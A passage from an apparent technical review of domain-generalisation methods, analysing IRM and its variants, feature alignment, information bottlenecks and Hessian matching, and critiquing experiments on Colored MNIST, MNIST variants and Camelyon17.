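The IRMv1 penalty depends on a single derivative in each domain, and errors of opposite sign can cancel in that derivative. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example where they do. The label is 1 or −1 with equal frequency, and two binary features, shape and colour, each indicate one of the classes. Shape indicates the wrong class for 10% of images in every domain. Colour indicates the wrong class for 20% in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test domain. The loss is half the squared difference between score and label. In the table, a positive score favours the class that the shape indicates.

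| Predictor | Score when shape and colour agree | Score when they disagree | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear head | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 approaches IRM with a linear head as its penalty weight grows, and IRM with a linear head relies on colour more than ERM does. In the first training domain, the ideal scores are 0.946 when the features agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The scores from IRM with a linear head are slightly too high in the first case, which is common, and clearly too low in the second, which is rare. The two errors cancel exactly in the derivative.

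The derivative is also zero in the second training domain, and in every other domain of this kind, because it is a linear function of colour's error rate and is zero at two different rates. Adding more of these domains to training therefore doesn't remove this solution. The solution still has a lower training loss than full IRM as long as colour is wrong for less than about 28% of images on average.

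All the predictors except the constant one still choose the class that the shape indicates, so they have the same 10% error rate in the test domain. The predictor trained with the practical penalty is worse than the ERM predictor here only in its confidence, so a benchmark that measures only accuracy would not detect the difference.

Full IRM can also select a feature that predicts poorly in a new domain. In another construction, two features X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and in every domain the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ and 0.3·X₂ given X₂. Either feature alone satisfies full IRM, but almost any two training domains rule out using both. X₁ is zero a third of the time in every domain, while the share of zeros in X₂ varies. If X₂ is rarely zero in training, it gives the lower loss, so IRM selects it. In a new domain where X₂ is almost always zero, its loss rises to nearly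 0.5, the loss of a constant predictor.

Nguyen and colleagues' example of a stable P(Y|Z) also failed because the feature value that was informative about the label became rare in the new domain. Requiring the same joint distribution of features and labels in every domain would exclude X₂, but no features can meet that requirement when class frequencies differ.

The same paper also gives a more favourable result for cases where inputs and labels take finitely many values and the domains form an analytic family. Almost any two training domains then identify all the predictors that satisfy full IRM. In an analytic family, behaviour over a small range determines behaviour everywhere. A family that is only continuous can behave differently outside the training range, so even infinitely many training domains may not identify these predictors.

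This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. An extractor can group finitely many inputs in only finitely many ways, and two domains are almost always enough to detect each grouping that isn't invariant. But linear combinations of environmental features form a continuum, and while E ≤ d_e, some combination can always pass the invariance test.

These results also assume that the learner knows the exact distributions. In finite samples, measured frequencies differ slightly from the true ones, so exactly invariant predictors usually no longer exist. In one example with three training domains, changing the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point left a predictor that always outputs zero as the solution of IRM with a linear head. The penalty weight must therefore stay finite when data are finite, and the paper offers no principled way to choose it.

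### When invariant features determine the label

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the image adds nothing about the label once those features are known, and *partially informative* otherwise. They expect invariant features to be fully informative for most images labelled by people, because an annotator naming the animal in a photo looks at the animal and not at the grass. If the animal is too blurred to recognise, the annotator may guess from the background, which makes the animal's features only partially informative.

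Their simplest example has an invariant feature x_inv that equals the label, 0 or 1, and a spurious feature x_spu that agrees with it in most training images, at a rate that varies by domain. A linear classifier computes

w_inv · (x_inv − ½) + w_spu · (x_spu − ½)

and predicts class 1 if the result is at least zero. Whenever w_inv is greater than the absolute value of w_spu, it makes no training errors. No head can do better than that in any domain, so all these classifiers satisfy IRM when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many training domains would not exclude the ones that use x_spu.

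Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5. As long as x_spu is 0 or 1, the classifier makes no errors, however often the two features disagree. But if a new domain has much greener grass and x_spu rises to 3, every class 0 image scores −0.5 + 1.25 = 0.75, and the classifier puts it in class 1.

Ahuja and colleagues generalise the example to linear classification where the features are fully informative and a gap separates the classes. The results depend on the support of a feature, the set of values it can take.

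- If the invariant features can take values outside their training support, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Several boundaries fit through the gap, and they disagree about some of the new values. Linear regression avoids this because enough training domains determine the slope.
- If invariant and spurious features jointly stay within the training support, both ERM and IRM generalise, even with some weight on spurious features.
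- If only the invariant features stay within it, both ERM and IRM fail.

IRM has no advantage over ERM in any of these cases. The second case is too optimistic for PACS, because a sketch combines colour and line in ways that no training photograph does.

### Limiting the information in the features

Ahuja and colleagues propose an information bottleneck as the repair. Among the features that predict well enough, the learner chooses those that retain the least information about the image, as measured by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the features. If x_inv and x_spu agree in 90% of images, recording both takes 1.47 bits and recording either one takes 1 bit. Using x_spu alone misclassifies 10% of images, so x_inv alone has the lowest entropy of the choices that make no errors.

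IB-IRM minimises the entropy of the classifier's output, subject to a limit on the average loss and to the IRM condition. A variant, IB-ERM, omits the IRM condition. Because entropy is hard to optimise directly, the practical version adds the variance of the output to the IRMv1 loss. Variance puts an upper limit on entropy, since a normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance.

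Without the IRM condition, the bottleneck can select a spurious feature when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose the label indicates whether two random bits differ, but noise flips it 25% of the time. A third bit, the background, disagrees with the label in 10% of images in one domain and 20% in another. The bottleneck selects the background because it takes one bit to record instead of two and gives fewer errors. The IRM condition excludes the background because its reliability changes between domains.

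Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM works in both settings:

- With fully informative features in linear classification, IB-IRM and IB-ERM generalise even if spurious features leave their training support, while ERM and IRM fail. The invariant features must stay within their own support.
- With partially informative features in linear regression and more than 2d sufficiently diverse domains, IB-IRM and IRM generalise, while IB-ERM and ERM fail.

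The first result also assumes that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Using any spurious feature then adds noise to the output and raises its entropy. A background that varies less than the animals in front of it might not satisfy this assumption.

An entropy penalty on the features can also remove class-shared features such as coat texture. IRM keeps these features, and a well-fitted head gives them little weight. For the invented detectors in domain A, the neck takes 1.00 bits to record, and adding texture raises this to 1.60 bits without changing any predicted class. The bottleneck therefore keeps the neck alone if the limit on errors is strict. Texture alone takes 0.61 bits, so the bottleneck would keep texture instead if the limit were 45% errors. If the classes also included guitars and houses, the bottleneck might keep texture because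 it separates animals from objects. Like Cheng and Li's necessity test, the bottleneck would also tend to discard features that are redundant in training, such as a giraffe's horns.

### Matching gradients and curvature

IRM requires the gradient of each domain's loss with respect to the head to be zero. Other methods only require the gradients to match across domains. IGA reduces their variance, and Fish increases their inner products. The two conditions coincide at a head that minimises the average training loss, because the gradients there average to zero, so if they are equal they must all be zero.

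Two domains can share a best head and still differ in how fast their losses rise around it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Hemati and colleagues show why it matters for transfer. Let H_S and H_T be the Hessians of the source and target losses at the shared best head. Near that head, the excess loss in each domain is about ½·ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the distance moved. If the curvature of the source loss is at least ν in every direction, a head with excess source loss of at most s satisfies ‖Δ‖² ≤ 2s/ν. Its excess losses in the two domains then differ by at most about

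(s/ν) · ‖H_T − H_S‖.

With s = 0.01, ν = 0.1 and a Hessian difference of 0.5, this comes to 0.05. (The printed bound squares 2s/ν, which does not follow from the derivation.)

The entries of the Hessian are products of features weighted by predicted probabilities, so matching Hessians resembles a weighted form of CORAL. Hemati and colleagues attribute CORAL's success to this resemblance. Labels appear in the gradient, through the prediction error, but not in the Hessian.

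*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) extends this account to several training domains and to higher-order derivatives. IRM and gradient matching concern the first derivative and Hessian matching concerns the second, so all three become special cases of one bound. The theory also covers training domains without a shared best head, as long as some head has a small gradient in every domain. The paper's method, CMA, calculates the head's gradients and Hessians exactly from a formula, whereas earlier methods used repeated backpropagation or random sampling.

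The bound assumes that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, but no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons yields a collection of sketches. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. However, that result lets the Gaussians be chosen freely, whereas the training domains are fixed. If the assumption did hold, the loss of any classifier in the new domain, including one trained with ERM, would be a weighted average of its losses in the training domains, and so no higher than the worst of them. The theory explains how the methods are related more convincingly than it explains why they would work on an unseen style.

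### How many samples and domains

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data in each domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, claims a rule for the number of samples N that each of E training domains needs:

N ≥ A/E + B.

A and B depend on the tolerated loss, and B also grows with the complexity of the set of classifiers. More domains would reduce the number of samples needed from each, but never to fewer than B.

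The proof has a gap because it assumes that one classifier fitted to all domains has an average training loss no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each domain. The shared classifier's loss is higher unless the same classifier is best in every domain. The argument also uses an upper bound on the loss, which can show how many samples are enough but not how many are necessary, so the minimum B would remain unproven even if the gap were closed.

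A companion paper, *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), claims that when samples are few, a stronger training penalty on the classifier's complexity tightens a bound on the gap between training loss and loss in new domains. But the proof takes a result for a classifier fixed in advance and applies it to one chosen from the data. Even if the bound held, a small gap would not guarantee low loss in new domains, because a very strong penalty can make both losses high.

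Both papers' bounds include a term for the difference between the training domains and the new ones. Zheng acknowledges that training cannot reduce this term. In the second paper, it equals 2.83·M times the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the training and new domains, where M is the highest possible loss. For distributions that don't overlap, such as photographs and sketches, the distance is 0.83 and the term is 2.35·M, so the bound exceeds any possible loss regardless of the number of samples.

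### IRM and alignment compared

The table compares the penalties. The row on the number of domains refers to linear extractors in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model.

| | Marginal alignment | Class-conditional alignment | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of labels in the penalty | None | Groups images by class | Measures prediction errors |
| Classes sampled at different rates | Conflicts with accurate classification | Compatible | Compatible if features determine the label |
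| Training domains needed to exclude environmental features | At least as many as class-conditional alignment | d_e + 1, or two if their variances differ | d_e + 1 |
| Left to the classification loss | Separating the classes | Separating the classes | Separating the classes |

IRM needs more training domains than its reputation suggests. In the cow and camel example, the combination of ground and sky has the same distribution within each class in both training domains, so class-conditional alignment accepts it, as IRM does. But if the variance of the environmental features differs between two training domains, any linear feature that uses them has a different spread in each domain, and class-conditional alignment excludes it. IRM still accepts combinations whose mean changes in proportion to their variance. Matching P(Z|Y) is the stricter condition, which is useful here, although it also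 penalised a harmless difference in dog breeds.

Label shift causes a different difficulty for IRM, one that does not arise in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model because class frequencies are fixed. If the share of class 1 rose from 50% to 80% in one domain, the best weights on the invariant features would stay the same, but the head's best constant offset would rise from 0 to 1.39. The invariant features would then fail the IRM condition, as the neck detector did. Features that fully determine the label are the exception, but Ahuja and colleagues found that IRM may exclude nothing when the invariant features are of this kind. In these models, IRM can therefore reject spurious features only when the invariant features leave some doubt about the label, and in that case label shift makes the invariant features violate the condition too.

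Weighting images by class, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues do for alignment, would avoid this conflict within the training set. But the head's offset may still be wrong for the class frequencies in the unseen domain.

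## What controlled experiments show

A proof about a training objective covers every solution the objective allows, but gradient descent reaches only some of them, so the proofs don't establish which solutions trained networks learn. This is hard to study with photographs because nobody can list all the features that separate giraffes from dogs, or know beforehand which of them will persist in a new domain. In a constructed dataset, the experimenter chooses the features and how reliably each predicts the label in each domain. If the features are colour and shape, the experimenter can calculate the best accuracy possible with either one alone, and a network's accuracy then indicates which of the two it uses.

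Experimenters also choose which kind of distribution shift to build into constructed data, so a method's success on that data is evidence only about that kind of shift.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a problem with two classes, two training domains and one test domain, as follows:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
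2. Flip the label of a random 25% of images in every domain.
3. Colour the image red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours in a fraction p of images. The fraction is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

If the two groups of digits are equally common, the construction has these properties:

| | Training, p = 0.2 | Training, p = 0.1 | Test, p = 0.9 |
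|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are red | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Digit indicates the right label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour indicates the right label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit and colour indicate the same label | 65% | 70% | 30% |

The label noise in step 2 is essential because without it, a network could classify every image correctly from the digit, and colour would add nothing. The noise makes colour a better predictor than the digit in both training domains, but relying on colour gives very poor accuracy in the test domain.

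Marginal alignment cannot remove colour, because half the images are red in every domain. The distribution of digits is also the same in every domain. The training domains differ only in how often digit and colour agree, which is in 65% of images in one and 70% in the other. A penalty on this small difference can fall to zero if the network drops either feature. Keeping colour then gives a lower classification loss than keeping the digit, because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average and the digit 75%. A strong alignment penalty could therefore make the network rely more on colour.

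Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can remove colour from the learned features. A red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training domain and 0.9 in the other, so no single classifier head is optimal for colour in both domains, whereas one head can be optimal for the digit in both. Two domains are enough because there is only one spurious feature, which agrees with the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues derived for linear feature extractors.

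Class-conditional alignment can also exclude colour, because the share of label 1 images that are red changes from 80% to 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind could in principle solve the task as well as IRM, but add that these methods would fail if the mix of digits differed between domains, for instance if one had many more sevens. In their experiment, they compared IRM only with ordinary training, not with an alignment method.

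### The reported accuracies

The figures from 2019 are averages over ten runs. The last two rows follow from the construction.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best rule using the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
| Best rule using colour alone | 85% | 10% |

ERM relied mainly on colour, as intended. Its training accuracy exceeded 85%, the most that any rule based on digit and colour can achieve on average, which suggests that the network memorised some of the flipped labels.

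IRM came much closer to the digit rule. Its two accuracies fit a simple model. Suppose that the network guesses the label from the digit, that this guess is right with probability s whatever the colour, and that the network follows the guess in a share q of the images where guess and colour disagree. Then

training accuracy = 0.85 − q · (0.85 − s),

test accuracy = 0.10 + q · (s − 0.10).

The reported values give q = 0.95 and s = 0.70. On this reading, IRM almost entirely stopped using colour but also recognised digits less well than the network without colour. Its test accuracy is eight points below 75%, and about five of those points would come from misread digits and three from its remaining use of colour.

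Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's score in each domain. For a perfectly invariant network, the curves for the three domains would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme scores. They attributed this separation to the small number of images with such scores.

The same paper reports a regression experiment with known true weights. Ten of the input coordinates are causes of the target and ten are effects of it, and a rotation mixes them in half of the eight versions. Training used 1,000 samples from three domains with different amounts of noise. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary regression in every version, often by orders of magnitude. It also did better than invariant causal prediction, an older method that tests which inputs have a stable relation to the target and tends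 to reject too many. With 20 coordinates and the fixed head of IRMv1, the linear guarantee would require at least 40 domains, so IRM can evidently sometimes succeed with fewer domains than the guarantee requires.

### Choosing the penalty weight without the test domain

In the regression experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the weight λ by performance in one of the three training domains. Their account of the Colored MNIST experiment does not explain how they chose λ. The selection method matters a great deal, because the ERM model is 16.6 points more accurate than the IRM model on the training domains. Selecting by training accuracy would therefore favor ERM, which scores 17.1% on the test domain.

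Validating on new images from the training domains would not help, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does there too. Holding out one training domain would not help either, because a colour rule learned in the domain with p = 0.1 is right for 80% of images in the domain with p = 0.2, while the best digit rule is right for only 75%. Validation would favour the digit only in a domain where colour is right less than 75% of the time, and the test domain is the only such domain in the dataset. Risk extrapolation had the same difficulty on coloured digits, where the training loss was lower when the penalty was too small.

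The 2019 result therefore shows that a network trained with the IRM penalty can classify images without relying on a spurious colour, but not that someone without access to the test domain would find the right penalty weight.

Later experiments with coloured digits were less favourable to IRM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the published IRM code on its own coloured-digit dataset, which had two labels and two colours for each label. One training set had four domains, each with a fixed colour for each label. The other had two domains, and each label's two colours were split 60:40 in the first domain and 40:60 in the second. IRM did no better than ERM with either training set, although a network given grey images classified perfectly.

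The implications of this result for IRM depend on the colours used in training. If no colour occurred with both labels, colour predicted the label perfectly in every training domain. Colour then satisfied the IRM condition as well as the digit did, so the theory predicts the failure.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* made colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one, reversing their roles in the original dataset. It compared the results with those of networks given only grey digits or only the colour. The failure that its theory predicts for IRMv1 was easiest to see in this reversed version. Success on the original dataset may therefore have depended partly on which feature was stable. Galstyan and colleagues altered the dataset differently, to diagnose what trained networks had learned.

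### Alignment that continues too long

Colored MNIST has no label shift, so it cannot test the lower bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for marginal alignment. Their experiment uses three existing digit datasets with different class frequencies, MNIST, USPS (9,298 images) and SVHN (99,289 images). It is less controlled than the others here because nobody constructed the domains to have particular properties, but it follows alignment over the course of training.

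All images were reduced to 16 by 16 pixels in greyscale, and the same small convolutional network was trained with DANN on four pairs of source and target domains. This is domain adaptation, so the network received unlabelled target images during training.

In all four cases, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the extractor and the domain classifier for too long can reduce target accuracy when class frequencies differ, and they regard this as consistent with their theorem. They report a similar pattern for larger networks on datasets they had artificially unbalanced.

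The decline is evidence against the common assumption that lower source error and closer alignment together bring lower target error, but its cause is less certain. The collections differ in appearance as well as in class frequencies, so continued training may also have matched the wrong classes, as in the interval example. Overfitting to the source is another possible cause. The published graph shows accuracy without DANN as a single horizontal line, so it does not show whether ordinary training would also have peaked and declined. The bound limits only the sum of the two errors, so it does not predict a steady decline.

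A better way to test the label-shift explanation would be to train on the same pair of collections twice, once with balanced classes and once without, and compare the declines.

Alignment would help domain generalisation if training stopped when target accuracy peaked, but in practice finding that peak requires labelled target images. Source accuracy can't be used to find it because source accuracy is still rising at that point.

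### Synthetic data with necessary and sufficient factors

The experiments above concern spurious features or class frequencies. Yang and colleagues constructed data to examine whether CaSN, which trains features to be necessary and sufficient for the label, finds the factors it should. Each example has a hidden binary factor SN, which is 1 half the time. The label equals SN except in a random 15% of cases. Two more binary factors are noisy copies of SN:

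- SF, which the paper calls sufficient but unnecessary, equals 1 whenever SN does. When SN is 0, SF is still 1 with probability 0.1.
- NC, called necessary but insufficient, equals 0 whenever SN does. When SN is 1, NC is 1 with probability 0.9.

A spurious factor has five coordinates, each equal to s · SN + (1 − s) · noise, where s is 0.1 or 0.7. A nonlinear function mixes all four factors into the input, and the experiment measures how strongly CaSN's features are related to each factor.

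The measure is distance correlation, which is 0 for independent variables and 1 for a perfect linear relation. The table gives the results for s = 0.1 and a minimum distance δ of 1.1. The other columns follow from the construction.

| Factor | Label is 1 if factor is 1 | Label is 1 if factor is 0 | Difference (PNS) | Correlation with SN | CaSN's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 |
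| SF | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| NC | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Spurious | – | – | – | 0.06 per coordinate | 0.13 |

CaSN's features were most closely related to SN, as intended. The relation was weaker with δ = 0.1, which Yang and colleagues take as support for requiring a minimum distance between a feature and its alternative.

The columns calculated from the construction also show two weaknesses in the test. The names SF and NC appear to be swapped. The favourable case requires SF, but SF doesn't guarantee it, because SF can be present without SN. By the paper's own definitions, SF is therefore the necessary factor and NC the sufficient one. The swap hardly affects the results, because the two scores are almost equal.

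A more serious problem is that the three factors are nearly the same variable. Features that encoded only SN would still have a distance correlation of 0.90 with both SF and NC. The factors also have similar PNS values, unlike the hypothetical texture and neck detectors. None of them is stable but almost useless for separating the classes, which is the kind of factor that causes the problem in the giraffe example.

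When s rises to 0.7, the features' correlation with SN stays about the same, at 0.91, while their correlation with the spurious factor rises from 0.13 to 0.37. Yang and colleagues interpret the rise as CaSN taking in some spurious information when more of it is available. But at s = 0.7 each spurious coordinate has a correlation of 0.76 with SN, so features that depended on SN alone would also be correlated with the spurious factor. The figure of 0.37 therefore does not show that CaSN used the spurious factor. One could test this by changing the spurious factor while keeping SN fixed and checking whether the predictions change.

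An ablation is more informative about class specificity. Yang and colleagues removed the term M, which penalises alternatives that get the same prediction, and repeated the experiment five times at s = 0.7. The reduced method still favoured the three causal factors over the spurious one, but could not reliably distinguish SN from SF. M therefore seems to help with its intended purpose, at least when the factors are this simple.

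The study uses a single domain, where the relation between the spurious factor and the label never changes, and it measures a correlation rather than accuracy in a new domain. It therefore provides evidence on whether CaSN can find a better predictor among similar ones, but not on whether doing so improves generalisation.

### Eight versions of MNIST

Cheng and Li do measure accuracy in new domains. They made eight versions of MNIST, each by applying one transformation to every image and keeping the labels for all ten digits. The four training domains are the original, noisy, blurred and reduced-contrast images. In the four test domains, the digits are rotated by 20 degrees, inverted from light on dark to dark on light, thickened, or thinned with some loss of contrast.

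Their method scores blocks of the feature vector for necessity and sufficiency and trains a new head on the few that score best. The comparison also includes GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in the worst training domain, and MLDG, which simulates domain shifts during training by treating some training domains as if they were new. The table gives accuracies in per cent, including both the printed average and the average recalculated from the four test domains.

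| Method | Rotated | Inverted | Thick | Thin | Average, recalculated | Average, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.75 | 9.79 | 90.67 | 38.41 | 57.91 | 57.91 |
| MMD | 96.52 | 34.21 | 93.73 | 52.43 | 69.22 | 69.22 |
| CDANN | 93.59 | 26.78 | 94.41 | 66.29 | 70.27 | 70.26 |
| IRM | 97.24 | 38.25 | 97.38 | 55.71 | 72.15 | 72.15 |
| CaSN with IRM penalty | 97.13 | 39.25 | 96.43 | 58.99 | 72.95 | 72.95 |
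| GroupDRO | 96.36 | 29.76 | 95.97 | 60.00 | 70.52 | 70.52 |
| MLDG | 96.04 | 41.56 | 97.37 | 27.39 | 65.59 | 65.09 |
| Best 2 segments | 95.86 | 83.42 | 94.48 | 75.29 | 87.26 | 87.26 |
| Best 3 segments | 95.52 | 85.43 | 94.73 | 75.83 | 87.88 | 87.38 |
| Best 4 segments | 95.64 | 80.93 | 94.84 | 75.12 | 86.63 | 86.88 |

Three printed averages differ from the averages calculated from their rows by a quarter to half a percentage point. Correcting them does not change the ranking of the methods and slightly increases the lead of the three-segment version. The errors matter mainly because they suggest that nobody checked the table closely. Other entries are hard to explain. On the training domains, for instance, CDANN scores 99.78% on digits with reduced contrast but only 96.23% on the clear originals. The table gives one number per cell and does not show how much results would vary between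 runs.

The advantage of segment selection comes entirely from two domains. On inverted digits it reaches 85.4% accuracy, while IRM reaches 38.3% and ERM performs at chance. On thin digits it beats the next best method by almost ten points. On rotated and thick digits it is one to three points behind IRM.

Cheng and Li attribute the result to removing features that are invariant but not causal. The construction partly supports this explanation. In all four training domains, the strokes are lighter than the background, so a detector for light strokes on a dark ground is stable and separates the digits well, but inversion makes it useless. No comparison between the training domains could have revealed the problem, which would explain why MMD, CDANN and IRM all do badly.

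But a detector of this kind is not shared between classes. It is like the pasture that never varied, and a segment that encoded it should also score well for necessity and sufficiency.

### Selection or latent space

The encoder's features may explain more of the robustness to inversion than the selection of segments does. Before scoring any segments, Cheng and Li train the encoder so that a generator can rebuild the image from its output. Such an encoder might store a digit's shape in some segments and its brightness in others. A head that used only the shape segments would then still classify inverted images correctly, provided that the encoder also separated shape from brightness in images unlike any it had seen.

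The paper calls the head trained on all segments its baseline, and the table lists a "baseline (ERM)", but the paper does not state whether the two are the same. If they are, selection alone raised accuracy on inverted digits from 9.8% to 85.4%, and the excluded segments must have been extremely harmful. If ERM was an ordinary network trained on pixels, the two methods differ in both the features they use and how they use them, and the results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

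The only comparison that holds the latent space fixed varies the number of segments kept. Keeping four segments instead of three lowers accuracy on inverted digits by 4.5 points, and keeping two lowers it by 2.0. This suggests that the choice of segments affects accuracy, but by much less than the gap to ERM. Training heads on all the segments and on three random segments would take little extra work and would settle how much the choice matters.

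ERM's result raises a similar doubt about the other baselines. IRM is 28 points better than ERM on inverted digits, although the training domains contain no unstable feature for its penalty to suppress. The same digits appear with the same labels in every domain, so a digit's shape determines its label equally well in all of them. A difference in architecture or tuning could account for part of the gap.

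### Which experiments concern class-shared features

| Experiment | What changes between domains | Kind of feature under test |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues | Reliability of colour | Spurious |
| Digit transfers, Zhao and colleagues | Appearance and class frequencies | None in isolation |
| Synthetic factors, Yang and colleagues | Nothing, as there is one domain | Slightly less necessary or sufficient, and spurious |
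| Eight versions of MNIST, Cheng and Li | Appearance | Stable in training, unreliable in a new domain |

Colored MNIST cleanly isolates a spurious feature, but none of the four experiments isolates a class-shared one. The synthetic factors come closest, because SF and NC are stable and separate the classes less well than SN does, but the difference is slight. Colored MNIST could not include the problem in the giraffe example because it has only two classes, and at least three are needed for a feature to separate two classes from the rest without separating them from each other.

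Such an experiment would be easy to construct. One could add a small mark to 90% of the threes and eights in every training domain and to no other digit, then test on images with the mark intact and the strokes partly erased. An otherwise identical dataset without the mark would serve as the control. If shared features cause the harm that Cheng and Li and others attribute to them, a network trained with alignment should make more errors on threes and eights with the mark than without it, and a loss that demands class-specific features should remove the extra errors. The comparison should use the total number of errors on these digits, because an increase in confusion between three and eight could arise merely from the mark redirecting errors that the erased strokes had already caused, as the coat texture did when the giraffe's neck was out of the picture.

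## What diagnosis of trained networks shows

An experimenter can find the source of a trained network's errors without constructed data by freezing its feature extractor and fitting new linear heads to the features. An error came from the old head if a new one removes it, and from the features if no linear head can.

With the giraffe, the feature extractor might have lost the information about the neck, which no classifier head could recover, or the classifier head might give too much weight to the coat texture.

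### Four components of the error

Galstyan and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. The table applies it to a hypothetical network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches.

| Head | Fitted to | Tested on | Error | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training domains | Training domains | 4% | Training underfit: 4 points |
| New | Sketches | Sketches | 9% | Inseparable test features: 5 points |
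| New | Training domains and sketches | Sketches | 15% | Misalignment: 6 points |
| Original | Training domains | Sketches | 28% | Head that fits only the training domains: 13 points |

Each component after the first is the increase over the row above, so the four add up to the final error of 28%. Even a head made for sketches gets 9% of them wrong. A head that has to serve all four domains gets 15% wrong, because sketched and photographed animals occupy somewhat different regions of feature space. A better head would remove the remaining 13 points without any change to the features. Finding that head requires labelled sketches, so the procedure is useful for diagnosis but not as a training method.

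The components can be negative if the new domain is easier than the training domains. The new heads come from logistic regression, which may not find the head with the fewest errors. The division of error between the last two components can also be arbitrary. In the interval example, where perfect alignment swapped the two classes, a head fitted to the target alone makes no errors there, while the original head misclassifies every target example. But every head has the same average error over both domains, so a head fitted to both could have any target error from 0 to 1.

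To measure invariance, Galstyan and colleagues train linear classifiers to predict the domain from the frozen features, then subtract the accuracy of guessing from the classifiers' accuracy. With three domains, a classifier that is right half the time scores 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17. A score of zero means no linear rule can tell the domains apart. They calculate this score for the training domains, for a set that includes an unseen domain, and for that set within each class. The within-class score detects swapped classes. In the interval example, the score is 0 for all points together and 0.5 within each class, the highest possible value for two domains.

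The decomposition can show whether a fault lies in the head or the features. It can't show whether errors concentrate on classes that share a feature, because neither measurement records which classes the network confuses.

### Invariance that stops at the training domains

Galstyan and colleagues applied these tools to a modified Colored MNIST with five domains, three for training, one for validation and one for testing. Each domain has its own random "colour" for each digit, a vector of 50 numbers. The colour identifies the digit perfectly within any domain, but the colours of an unseen domain are new.

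Ordinary training and nearly all the penalties produced the same pattern. Linear classifiers could not tell the training domains apart, but they could easily pick out the unseen one. The training error and the error of a head fitted to the unseen domain were both close to zero, so the features still separated the digits. The failure lay in misalignment and in the head, and the error on the validation domain was usually above 0.8. (The description suggests a task with three digits. Guessing would then be wrong two-thirds of the time, so the new colours must have actively misled the head.)

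The construction explains why the penalties did not help. A network can learn every training colour separately and map it to the right digit. Within each class, its features are then identical across the training domains, and one head is optimal for every domain, so neither alignment nor IRM penalises it. But the network can still map an image in a new colour to anywhere in feature space.

One penalty that did work was the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of statistical dependence, applied here to the features and the domain. With a weight near 1, the features became invariant across all domains, including the unseen ones, and the test error fell to 0.09, the same as the training error. A larger weight made the features collapse and raised the training error. With a weight of 0.1, the total error stayed above 0.7 throughout training, although its source moved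 from underfitting to the other three components.

It is not obvious why HSIC succeeded, because the colour-by-colour solution incurs no HSIC penalty either. One possible reason is that a detector for a single colour responds in only one domain, so the penalty may suppress it before the network combines several such detectors into one signal per digit. The setting was also favourable to HSIC, since Galstyan and others had introduced both the method and an earlier version of this dataset in the same paper.

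### Greater invariance with worse features

The tumour images of Camelyon17 gave a different pattern. With every method, the unseen validation hospital was hardly easier to distinguish than the training hospitals were. For the networks that performed well, inseparable features were the largest component of the error on that hospital, meaning that even a head fitted to its images made many mistakes. The size of this component varied widely between epochs and random seeds, and invariance did not correlate with error.

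In the first epochs, linear classifiers could distinguish the hospitals, the inseparable component was fairly stable, and most of the error on the test hospital came from the head. The inseparable component began to fluctuate strongly only later, once the features had become more invariant. This order suggests that the network was discarding information that distinguished the hospitals and, with it, information about tumours in the unseen hospitals.

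Ordinary training moved in the same direction without any penalty, so this is not evidence against alignment penalties in particular. Both changes also happened as training went on, so either could be a by-product of longer training. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor features on unseen domains is unclear.

They then tried to avoid losing information by keeping the features fixed. They froze a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using a method called BYOL, and trained only a linear head. The table gives error rates on the two unseen hospitals.

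| Features | Head | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | ERM | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| Frozen BYOL | ERM | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Frozen BYOL | ERM without weight decay | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Frozen BYOL | IRM | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| Frozen BYOL | Refitted with unseen-domain data | 0.123 | 0.062 |

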